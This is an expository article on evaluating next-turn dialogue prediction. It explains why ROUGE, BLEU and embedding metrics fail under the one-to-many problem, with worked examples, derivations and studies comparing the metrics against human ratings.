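# Scoring next-turn dialogue predictions: the weakness of ROUGE and similar metrics, and multiple-choice response selection as an alternative

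## Predicting the next turn of a conversation and scoring the prediction

In next-turn prediction, a language model reads a conversation up to some point and must either produce the next turn or pick it out of a list. Researchers use the task to train and test chatbots, and to build models that stand in for human speakers. The usual metrics for scoring predictions, BLEU and ROUGE, came from machine translation and summarisation and count the words that a prediction shares with the recorded turn. They do poorly on conversation because people can answer the same remark in many different ways. Response selection is a multiple-choice alternative in which the model has to find the real next turn among wrong ones.

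*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an emergency call. The operator asks what the problem is, and the caller wants to report a break-in. In the recorded dialogue, the operator then asks, "When was this break-in?" The two turns before that question are the context. The question is the reference reply, which is the reply somebody actually gave and serves as the answer key. Cutting the call one turn earlier leaves only the operator's greeting as context, and the model has to predict what the caller says.

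*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) defines the context as $x = (u_1, \dots, u_{t-1})$, where each $u$ is one turn, and the reference reply as $y = u_t$. It cuts every dialogue after each turn but the last, so a dialogue of $n$ turns gives $n-1$ exercises. The 11,118 training conversations in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues written by people, produced 76,052 exercises. Much of the task's appeal is that nobody has to write an answer key.

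### A good reply, or this person's reply

Suppose the model takes the operator's place and writes "Is anyone hurt or injured?" A company building an emergency chatbot would be happy with that because it cares about quality, or whether the reply is a good one. A researcher who wants to know what this operator says to callers cares about fidelity, or whether the reply matches what the operator said, and would mark it wrong or at best half right.

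Fidelity matters most for user simulators, models that play the human side of a conversation so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting a chatbot to act like a user works badly, and that better assistants make worse simulators. Developers train assistants to write complete, tidy, cooperative text, whereas real users leave things out, phrase requests oddly and often type little. In tests on coding and maths conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 74.6% when a prompted chatbot played the user, but 57.4% when the user was a simulator trained on real people's turns.

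A model can therefore do well on quality and badly on fidelity. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) measured both. Professional writers composed the dialogues, and language models predicted each next turn without seeing it. Five raters compared every prediction with the writer's turn, grading how closely it matched in content and style and, separately, whether it was a reasonable reply. In one item, a user asks how to check whether a printer is the default one. The writer's reply names the menus to open on Windows and on a Mac. The model's reply names them too, but adds more instructions and troubleshooting. One rater gave it full marks for reasonableness, 3 out of 5 for content and the lowest grade for style.

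Across the whole study, reasonableness scores were "fairly flat" from model to model, while the content and style grades separated older models from newer ones. This may be partly because raters could only answer yes or no on reasonableness. But the pilot studies had shown that people struggle to rank one reasonable reply above another, so a finer scale might have added mostly noise.

*Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of two user simulators reverses depending on the score used. A language model that never saw the real user's turn graded each simulated turn for validity in context and for authenticity as a user. GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, got 80.8 for validity and 89.7 for authenticity, while USP, a smaller model trained to imitate users, got 72.6 and 79.2. But USP's style was much more similar to what the real users wrote, at 0.397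 against 0.141 for GPT-4o. (The two models scored about the same on similarity of meaning, at 0.475 and 0.455.) The authenticity grade was supposed to capture whether a turn sounded like a natural user, yet it favoured the model whose style was further from the real users'. A grader without the reference reply can tell whether a turn is plausible, but it has much less evidence about whether real users write that way.

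Fidelity can be defined in different ways. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) aim to match the stance, emotion and other attitudes behind a reply rather than its exact wording, because even the same user may not write the same reply twice. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) aim to match the whole distribution of what people write in a given context. The right target depends on what the simulator is for, a point *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) makes about validating simulators in general.

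### One context, many replies

All of this stems from the one-to-many problem, which is that a context allows many good replies but only one or a few of them are recorded. For the emergency call, Gupta and colleagues list four good replies besides the reference, including "Was anything stolen?" and "I will send someone right away." The latter shares no words with the reference and little of its meaning.

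Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, traced the problem to facts that the context leaves out. Ask somebody a question and the answer may depend on their hobby, which the conversation so far has not mentioned. Kang and colleagues put the same thought into a formula:

$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz$$

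Here $c$ is the context, $u$ is a possible next turn, and $z$ is everything hidden about the speaker, including who they are, what they believe and what they want. The formula averages over the speakers who might plausibly be talking. When the context contains little information about the speaker, the average covers many kinds of people, so the predicted replies vary more.

The number of plausible replies varies a lot from turn to turn. Gupta and colleagues note that "Would you like to dance?" leaves fewer options than "What did you do yesterday?" *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (Lee, Lee and Gan, 2025) gives an example in which a couple discusses a discounted honeymoon package and one speaker breaks off just before naming the place. Five language models finished the exchange with the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. All five are plausible, and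 nothing in the context favours any of them.

Subasic and colleagues argue that task-oriented dialogue mostly avoids the problem, because a question like how to make a Caesar salad has something close to a right answer. To check, they had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 contexts from their dialogues and each of 100 open-ended questions, then judge whether the paired replies had similar content. It judged them similar for 93% of the dialogue contexts and 74% of the open-ended questions. The ordering is believable, but both percentages are probably too high. The same chatbot wrote both replies, and Kang and colleagues find that chatbots produce a narrower range of language than people do, so replies from two people would likely match less often.

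Because of the one-to-many problem, good replies lose marks in a test of quality when they differ from the recorded reply. The problem also affects tests of fidelity. Even a perfect model of the speaker will usually miss the exact reply, because the speaker could have said something else.

### The families of score

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) defines a metric as a function $f(c, r, g) \to s$ that maps the context $c$, the model's reply $r$ and the reference reply $g$ to a number $s$. A metric that needs only $c$ and $r$ is reference-free.

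Overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and n-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive words) that $r$ and $g$ have in common. Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. It then measures how close the two vectors are. Likelihood scoring uses the probability that the model assigns to the reference reply, so the model doesn't need to write a prediction. In response selection, the model chooses from the reference reply and several distractors (candidates that count as wrong), and its score depends on how often it picks the reference reply.

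A model judge is a language model that grades the prediction, whether or not it is given the reference reply. The judge in *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance* (2026), for instance, is given the context, the prediction and the real turn, and scores the prediction between 0 and 1 on matching intent and related meaning. Human raters grade replies on a scale or choose the better of two. Their ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and researchers check the other scores against them.

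Overlap, embedding similarity, likelihood and selection all use the reference reply, so they are closer to measuring fidelity than quality. Researchers have still used overlap metrics to judge the quality of chatbots. Model judges and human raters can assess either one, depending on what they are shown and asked.

### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model works through a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. Take the reference reply "When was this break-in?" and treat it as five tokens, counting the question mark. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole reply is the product, 0.004. Products like this become tiny for long replies, so it is easier to add logarithms:

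$$-2.30 - 0.69 - 1.61 - 0.69 - 0.22 \approx -5.52$$

That sum is the log-likelihood of the reply. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Longer replies pile up more negative terms, so researchers often divide by the number of tokens, here giving about $-1.10$ per token. Perplexity is the same figure with the sign flipped and the logarithm undone:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{-L/N}$$

Here $L$ is the log-likelihood and $N$ is the number of tokens. In the example, the perplexity is $e^{1.10}$, or about 3, which is equivalent on average to choosing evenly among three tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Naous and colleagues and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) both apply this formula to the turns of real users. On one collection of chatbot conversations, with a summary of the user's goal supplied, the simulator Naous and colleagues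 trained reached a perplexity of 4.33, compared with 21.40 for an ordinary assistant model of similar size.

Likelihood copes with the one-to-many problem in a way that suits fidelity and not quality. Imagine that operators choose evenly among five replies to the break-in call. A model that gives each reply a probability of 0.2 has an average log-likelihood of $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$. A second model puts 0.96 on one of the five and 0.01 on each of the rest. It says something perfectly sensible nearly every time, and a rater of quality would have no complaint. Its average log-likelihood is about $-3.69$, because four times out of five the operator says something the model had all but ruled out. In general,

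$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(u \mid c)\right] = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where $H(p^*)$ is the unpredictability of the people themselves and the KL term, never negative, measures how far the model's distribution lies from theirs. Only the KL term is the model's fault. In the example $H$ is 1.61, so no model of any kind could average better than $-1.61$.

This makes a single perplexity figure hard to interpret, because nobody knows $H$ for real conversation. Kang and colleagues suggest comparing a model's perplexity on human turns with its perplexity on turns it generated itself. The two would roughly match if the model had captured the human distribution. Per-token perplexities are not directly comparable between models that split text into different tokens, and computing perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities. Yeh and colleagues left perplexity out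 of their comparison of 23 metrics because they had no access to the models that generated the replies.

### Checking a metric against human ratings

To test whether a metric is useful, researchers score a set of replies with it, have people rate the same replies, and compute a correlation coefficient between the two lists. The coefficient runs from $-1$ to $1$, where 1 means the lists agree perfectly and 0 means the metric's scores are no help in predicting the ratings. Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the data, so the sizes of the differences between scores matter, while Spearman's uses only the rank order. If people rate four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a metric gives them 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.90, Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1 and Pearson's is about 0.79.

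The correlation can be calculated over single replies or over whole systems. Gupta and colleagues collected replies to 100 contexts from four models and a human, which gives 500 pairs of scores for single replies. To compare systems, they averaged each source's scores over the 100 contexts, which leaves five pairs. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses a variant for single items that computes the correlation among the competing outputs for each item, then averages over the items, so that differences in difficulty between items don't raise a metric's correlation.

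Scoring single replies and ranking whole systems are different tests of a metric, and their results can disagree. Averaging cancels random error, so a metric that is nearly useless on any one reply may still rank systems correctly. But a handful of systems is very little data. With five systems, a Pearson correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, while with 500 replies 0.09 is enough. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) shows both effects on another text-generation task. Its sentence-level correlations were all significant but fairly low, while its system-level correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 and only the highest was significant.

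Human ratings are also noisy. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reported nearly the same results for its models in two separate rounds of rating, with a correlation of 0.969. Raters agree less on single replies. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and no metric can track ratings closely when raters differ that much.

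The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) warns that a low correlation can also mean that the metric and the raters were measuring different things. Gupta and colleagues asked raters how appropriate a reply was, while Subasic and colleagues asked, among other things, whether it had the same content as the reference reply. A metric could correlate well with ratings of appropriateness and still not help someone build a user simulator.

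## What ROUGE and BLEU compute, and why many valid replies defeat them

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to score machine translations. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 to score automatic summaries. Dialogue researchers later borrowed both metrics as cheap substitutes for human raters.

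### ROUGE

Write $\hat y$ for the prediction, $y$ for the reference reply and $C_w(y)$ for the number of times the n-gram $w$ occurs in $y$. Then

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{w} \min\big(C_w(\hat y),\, C_w(y)\big)}{\sum_{w} C_w(y)}$$

where the sums run over all n-grams of length $N$. The top of the fraction counts the n-grams that occur in both texts, and the bottom counts all those in the reference. ROUGE-N is therefore the share of the reference that turns up in the prediction, which statisticians call recall. That makes sense for summaries, because a summary that omits half of what a human summariser thought important ought to lose about half its marks.

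A long prediction can get a higher recall because it has more chances to include the right words. So researchers often also compute precision $P$, dividing the same count by the number of n-grams in the prediction. They then report the F-score $2PR/(P+R)$, where $R$ is the recall.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of n-grams. This is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. "I really hate that" and "I hate all that" have the subsequence "I hate that" in common. If the subsequence has $\ell$ words, the reference $m$ and the prediction $n$, then

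$$R = \frac{\ell}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\ell}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. At $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to $2\ell/(m+n)$, which is $0.75$ for the two four-word sentences.

### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{w} \min\big(C_w(\hat y),\, C_w(y)\big)}{\sum_{w} C_w(\hat y)}$$

Taking the minimum is called clipping. It lowers the precision of the prediction "something something something" from 1 to 1/3 when the reference contains the word once.

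Precision has the opposite loophole to recall, because a system can play safe by writing very little. BLEU closes it with a brevity penalty:

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat y| > |y| \\ e^{\,1-|y|/|\hat y|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A one-word prediction against a nine-word reference has its score multiplied by $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. The full metric is

$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\Big)$$

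and $N$ is usually 4. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

The exponential of averaged logarithms is a geometric mean, so a single $p_n$ of zero makes the whole score zero. This was unlikely in the setting Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for. They added up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, and in a large set of translations some four-word sequence almost always matches. They also designed BLEU for several reference translations per sentence, where an n-gram counts if it occurs in any of them. Dialogue researchers often have one reference and want to score one reply, so zeros are common. The usual fix, called smoothing, is to add a small constant to the n-gram counts.

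### Why conversation leaves the wording freer

Two people writing in the same situation may want to say different things, or may say the same thing in different words. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Comes Next?* that the message varies very little in translation, because the source sentence almost completely determines it. But a conversation might continue with a request, an assertion or a question.

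They measured the difference on collections in which several people had done the same task. The translation data had ten extra human translations for each of 500 sentences, and the dialogue data had five extra replies for each of 1,028 short conversations. They computed the fraction of words that did not match between random pairs of human texts. Translations of the same sentence were fairly similar. Dialogue replies varied more than translations, simplified sentences or stories written from the same prompt, and many pairs of replies had no words in common.

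The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. The same annotator often wrote several of the replies to a conversation and could deliberately make them different. The instructions also ruled out short generic answers like "Sure", which different people would be most likely to share. Still, only a very large correction would bring dialogue down to the level of translation.

Summaries are closer to translations in this respect, because the document supplies the names, facts and much of the vocabulary. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes the one-to-many problem as greater in conversation than in translation, summarisation or paraphrasing. Some dialogue systems, however, resemble translators. In a booking system, one component may select the information to give the caller, such as a train's departure time, and another only has to phrase it. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) expect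 BLEU to work better for such systems in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, although they did not test this.

### A sensible reply that scores zero

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an exchange in which one speaker asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John answers, "Why don't we go see a movie?" The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!"

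If we ignore punctuation and count "let's" as one word, the reference and the model's reply each have nine words. They have no words in common, so ROUGE and BLEU are both zero for every n-gram length.

Now take an invented prediction that copies the reference but swaps "hate" for "love". Eight of its nine words match, so ROUGE-1 is $8/9$, or 0.89. The longest common subsequence also has eight words, so ROUGE-L is 0.89 too. The wrong word spoils two of the eight word pairs, three of the seven triples and three of the six four-word sequences. The brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths are equal, and

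$$\text{BLEU-4} = \Big(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}\Big)^{1/4} \approx 0.66$$

The table adds another invented prediction, which says roughly what the reference says in other words.

| Prediction | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out! | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active. | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
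| No thanks, films bore me. Fancy a run? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores rank the worse reply above the better one. The Turing reply is fine, but the near-copy gives loving films as the reason for not seeing one.

The results are more mixed if the scores are meant to test fidelity. The real speaker turned the film down and the Turing reply accepts it, so its low score is fair. The near-copy at least declines, but so does the suggestion of a run, which makes the right decision for the right reason and still scores zero. Overlap metrics can't distinguish a reply that means something else from one that means the same thing in different words.

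### The best strategy for an overlap score

The trouble goes beyond unlucky examples. Fix a context, and let $p(b)$ be the probability that a person gives reply $b$, $q(a)$ the probability that the model gives reply $a$, and $s(a,b)$ the overlap score between the two. The model can't see which reply the person will give, so its expected score is

$$E(q) = \sum_a \sum_b q(a)\,p(b)\,s(a,b) = \sum_a q(a)\,\bar s(a), \qquad \bar s(a) = \sum_b p(b)\,s(a,b)$$

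Here $\bar s(a)$ is the average overlap between reply $a$ and the things people say, which doesn't depend on the model. The expected score is an average of the $\bar s(a)$ values weighted by $q$, which the model determines. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the best strategy is to always give the reply with the highest average overlap.

A perfect predictor, with $q = p$, gives each reply as often as people do. Its score is the average of $\bar s$ over human replies, so it scores lower than the repetitive strategy unless all those replies tie for the highest value. Average log-likelihood doesn't have this defect, because the true distribution scores best on it. The argument is exact for ROUGE, and for BLEU computed reply by reply and then averaged. It is only a guide for BLEU computed over a whole test set, because that score is not an average of single-reply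 scores.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose people answer "What did you do yesterday?" with one of these ten replies, all equally likely:

- I went to the beach
- I took the dog swimming
- I stayed home and read
- I drove to my sister's
- I painted the spare bedroom
- I had to work late
- I cooked dinner for friends
- I slept until nearly noon
- I watched the cup final
- I flew back to Leeds

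They share few words except "I", which appears in all of them, and "the" and "to", which each appear in four. The next table gives the expected F-scores of four strategies.

| Strategy | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one of the ten at random, as people do | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Always "I went to the beach" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Always "I went to the shops" | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Always "I to the" | 0.45 | 0.03 |

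The perfect predictor gets the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the four. A model that always talks about the beach scores higher, and so does one that always mentions the shops, a bland answer that nobody on the list gave. "I to the" isn't a sentence, but it scores highest because all its words appear in many replies.

ROUGE-2 removes most of this advantage, since the ten replies have no word pairs in common. But then a real reply gets a perfect score if it is the one on record and zero otherwise. The perfect predictor gets zero nine times out of ten, so its average is the same as that of the model that always gives the beach reply. Longer n-grams make it harder to raise the score with common words, but they also make the metric close to a test of exact matching.

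Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that high BLEU scores show that a model writes like a human, though it may not reproduce the variety of what people say. The derivation supports the point about variety. The claim about writing like a human is plausible for matches of four-word sequences, which rarely happen by accident, but much weaker for matches of single words.

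Something similar happens with real data, where a model's replies can get higher BLEU scores than human ones. Zhang and colleagues trained DialoGPT, a language model, on 147 million Reddit exchanges. They generated replies with and without beam search, which keeps the most probable partial replies at each step and ends up near the model's single most probable reply. They also held out one human reply per context and scored it against the other human replies. On a Reddit test set with several references per context, the medium-sized model got a BLEU-4 of 7.92% with beam search and about 4.6% without, while the human replies got 7.48%. On a separate test with five references per context, replies generated with beam search got 6.05%, almost double the 3.13% for human replies.

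Zhang and colleagues explain this with the break-in call from Gupta and colleagues. A model trained to find the most likely reply tends to produce one near the "geometric center" of all the possible replies, while each human reply is some distance from it. A reply near the centre can be closer to the references than another human reply is, so Zhang and colleagues don't take the result to mean that the model writes more realistic replies than people.

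The human ratings fit that reading. Judges found the replies without beam search more relevant (50% of judgements against 40%, the rest neutral) and more human-like (54% against 40%), even though beam search raised BLEU by more than half. Blandness probably doesn't fully explain the preference, because beam search also increased the variety of word pairs in the output.

### More references

Collecting more reference replies reduces the harm, because the references then cover more of what people might say. The expected score is still linear in $q$, so some fixed reply still does at least as well as any mixture. If the references covered everything people might say, every valid reply would get the maximum score, and the perfect predictor would tie for the best expected score.

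Collecting several reference replies to the same context is hard. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*, explain that searching recorded conversations for a second reply soon fails, because the longer the context, the less likely it is to occur twice. Paying writers for more replies works for translation, a fairly unambiguous task, but Galley and colleagues think it is more questionable for something as subjective as conversation.

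In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) tried to account for the many valid replies by collecting several references for each Twitter test item. They searched 29 million exchanges for up to 15 in which both the message and the reply resembled the original. Human raters then scored how well each retrieved reply fitted its new context, and the team kept those that averaged at least 4 out of 5, which left about 3.6 references per item.

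The search ranks candidates partly by the words they share with the original reply, so it tends to find more replies of the same sort. It is least likely to find the replies most needed as references, which are those with a quite different aim, such as saying yes to the film instead of no.

ΔBLEU extends the approach by also keeping the bad candidates. Human raters give each reference a weight between $-1$ and $1$, and a matching n-gram takes the highest weight among the references that contain it. One item ends with the message "aww, i can imagine their disappointment", about two cousins who had mistaken a friend for Rihanna. The search retrieved the reply "the weather in russia is very cool" from an exchange about snow, and it got a weight of $-0.7$. Matching its words can therefore lower a model's score. The weights help to distinguish good matches from bad ones, but a good reply still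 gets no credit if it shares no n-grams with the references.

### Short replies and common words

Replies in conversation are often short, so BLEU has few word sequences to count. A five-word reply has two four-word sequences and a three-word reply has none. Liu and colleagues found that only four of the replies in their survey had a BLEU-4 above $10^{-9}$. The other scores came almost entirely from the smoothing constant, so BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 behaved like scaled-down, noisier versions of BLEU-2. They recommend BLEU-2 for anyone who insists on using BLEU for dialogue.

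Many of the words that do match are function words. In the example about yesterday, different replies match only on "I", "the" and "to". When Liu and colleagues removed such words and the punctuation from their Twitter replies, BLEU-2's already modest agreement with human ratings weakened, which suggests that part of that agreement had come from words that carry little meaning.

Length also affects BLEU scores more than it should. Liu and colleagues split the Twitter replies by how far their length was from the reference's. Replies within about six words of the reference's length had an average BLEU-1 of 0.17, while the rest averaged 0.10, but people rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57 out of 5.

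Scores on single replies are also noisy, even for a perfect model. In the example of ten replies, the perfect predictor gets a ROUGE-1 of 1.0 a tenth of the time, 0.4 about a quarter of the time and 0.2 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.24, over three times the gap between its average score and that of the model that always predicts the beach reply, so a score on one reply is almost no evidence of which model is better.

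Averaging reduces the noise, which is why Galley and colleagues compared systems on batches of 100 replies. With 1,000 contexts like this one, the uncertainty in the average falls below 0.01. But the perfect predictor still averages 0.33 and the repetitive one 0.40, so a bigger test set only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

### How low human replies score

Sordoni and colleagues took one reply at random from each item's set of references and computed its BLEU score against the rest. Over 100 repeated draws, the average was 6.08 out of 100, compared with 3.21 for a system adapted from machine translation and 0.33 for randomly chosen replies. Serban and colleagues cite this work when they write that even people asked to predict the next turn get fairly low BLEU scores, but the experiment was slightly different because it did not have anyone predict the next turn.

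BLEU puts the three in the right order, but human text scores less than six points above random text on a scale of 100. The human score may also be too high, because the references were found by searching for similar wording and so probably resemble one another more than independent replies would.

The human score of 3.13% in Zhang and colleagues' work avoids that problem because at least six Reddit users had answered each message. A real person's reply scored that low even with five references to match. People deliberately trying to guess the next turn might do better, but neither experiment tested that.

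### What embedding metrics repair

One way to soften exact matching is to give credit for related words. METEOR, another metric from machine translation, accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word. Embedding metrics go further and compare vectors. In greedy matching, one of the versions Liu and colleagues examined, each word of the reference is paired with the most similar word in the prediction:

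$$G(y, \hat y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{w \in y}\; \max_{\hat w \in \hat y}\; \cos(e_w, e_{\hat w})$$

Here $e_w$ is the vector for word $w$, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The final score averages $G(y,\hat y)$ and $G(\hat y,y)$. BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses very similar matching but takes its vectors from the language model BERT. A word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about a river and a sentence about a loan.

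This gives paraphrases much of the credit they lose under exact word matching. "No thanks, films bore me. Fancy a run?" would no longer score zero, because "bore" is related to "hate" and "run" to "active".

Matching with word vectors does little about the near-copy that replaces "hate" with "love". Older methods build a word's vector from the words that appear near it, and opposites appear near similar words. In greedy matching with these vectors, eight words match perfectly and "love" gets partial credit because its vector is similar to that of "hate". If their cosine similarity were 0.5, the score would rise from 0.89 to 0.94.

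Liu and colleagues found a similar case on Twitter. One user says they have never felt sadder and asks whether the other really wants to hear the story. The reference reply is that they have all day and "youre welcome". A model's reply, "i'm just so happy for you", scored well on the embedding metrics but poorly with human raters. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the repeated "i" and to the vectors for "happy" and "welcome" probably being close. They conclude that simple averages of word vectors mostly measure whether a reply is on topic. BERT's vectors are considerably better than the ones they tested, so such crude mistakes should be rarer with BERTScore.

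Better vectors don't help when a valid reply means something different from the reference. Giulianelli and colleagues group BERTScore with BLEU and ROUGE because they all compare a prediction with a reference, and a handful of references can't represent everything a person might reasonably say.

The same conclusion holds even for a metric that judges meaning perfectly, since the derivation never assumed that $s$ counts words. Suppose the metric gives 1 to any reply with the same meaning as the reference and 0 to any other, and that 60% of people would decline the film while 40% would accept. A model that always declines scores 0.6 on average, while a model that declines and accepts as often as people do scores $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$.

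## Studies comparing overlap scores with human ratings

The calculations for ROUGE and BLEU show that overlap scores can rank replies wrongly. Comparisons with human ratings measure how poorly the scores perform on replies from real models. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison in 2016, and much of the later work examines exceptions they suggested.

### Twitter chat and Ubuntu help

Liu and colleagues used casual chat from Twitter and conversations from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 contexts from each and gathered five replies to every context. A person wrote one reply, another was a random turn from elsewhere in the test set, and three came from models. TF-IDF, a word-matching search method, and the Dual Encoder, a neural network, each retrieved an existing human turn. The third model, a neural network called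 HRED, generated new text.

That gave 100 replies per collection. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated them from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. The table gives Spearman correlations between the ratings and some of the metrics.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
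| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Greedy matching of word vectors | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that the raters agreed consistently with one another, so disagreement among people does not explain why the metrics failed to match their ratings. The range of replies, from random turns to human answers, should also have helped the metrics, because big differences in quality are easier to detect than small ones.

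With 100 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant at the 5% level. On Twitter, BLEU-2 and BLEU-4 have correlations well above this threshold, the word-vector metrics are just above it, and ROUGE is below it. On Ubuntu, no metric reaches it. Liu and colleagues suspect that good Ubuntu replies depend on specific technical words that their models rarely produced, and that replies there may also vary more.

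The study is much weaker evidence about which metric is best. On Twitter, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE's correlation with human ratings (about −0.07 to 0.31) overlaps with the interval for BLEU-2 (about 0.17 to 0.52). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 100 replies as independent even though the replies share 20 contexts. Liu and colleagues also think BLEU-2's correlation is positive because many replies scored zero, so the metric may have done little more than separate replies with some match from replies with none.

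Their paper also shows that comparing models by score alone can be misleading. On the full Ubuntu test set, the Dual Encoder scored 0.65 on the metric that averages word vectors, while the two versions of TF-IDF scored 0.54 and 0.57. These gaps are much larger than the margin of error, which was only 0.003, but the same metric had a correlation of −0.14 with human ratings on the Ubuntu replies that people rated. A small margin of error means that more test data would hardly change the score, but it isn't evidence that the score tracks quality.

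Liu and colleagues used fairly open conversation with one reference reply per context, and they called for research on narrower tasks and on how extra references change the correlations. They also noted that a larger sample might raise the correlations for BLEU-3 and BLEU-4, since more of the scores would be above zero.

### Newer models and likeness to the reference

The models in that study were weak by today's standards. Subasic and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine much newer models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, on UPHELD, their collection of professionally written dialogues. To check the raters, they mixed in random turns and the writers' own turns reworded by GPT-4o. As expected, the raters scored the random turns lowest and the reworded turns highest.

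| Metric | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Message embeddings | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Model judges (four versions) | 0.23 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.13 |

Message embeddings compare whole turns, whereas BERTScore matches them word by word.

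The content column measures fidelity to the reference. The instructions told raters to consider whether the two turns gave the same information and whether one could replace the other without changing the conversation. A good reply that differed from the reference should therefore have received a low content mark from both the raters and ROUGE, so the one-to-many problem can't explain why ROUGE-1 only reached a correlation of 0.34. The correlation is low mostly because people can give the same information in different words, or different information in similar words.

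In one of the tutoring dialogues, a student asks how much money Janet has if she starts with five dollars, spends three and gets a dollar fifty back. In the writer's version, the tutor answers "three dollars and fifty cents" and offers to explain. The model's version works through the sum in numbered steps and arrives at "$3.50". Word matching gives no credit for the shared answer, because one turn has it in words and the other in figures. The human rater also gave the model's turn a low score for content, 2 out of 5, but full marks for reasonableness.

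The low mark probably has to do with length. The instructions capped the content mark at 3 for a reply that contained everything in the writer's turn but was wordier. The paper's ROUGE formulas are the recall versions, which never go down when a reply gets longer. So the raters were told to penalise wordiness that doesn't lower these scores, and the F-score version of ROUGE might have agreed with the raters better.

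Reasonableness ratings are closer to what Liu and colleagues asked about, and all three versions of ROUGE correlate with them at 0.11 or 0.12. These correlations are low partly because raters found more than 80% of every model's turns reasonable, which leaves little variation to predict. But the correlation for message embeddings drops from 0.58 with content ratings to 0.01 with reasonableness ratings, as one would expect if many turns unlike the writer's were good.

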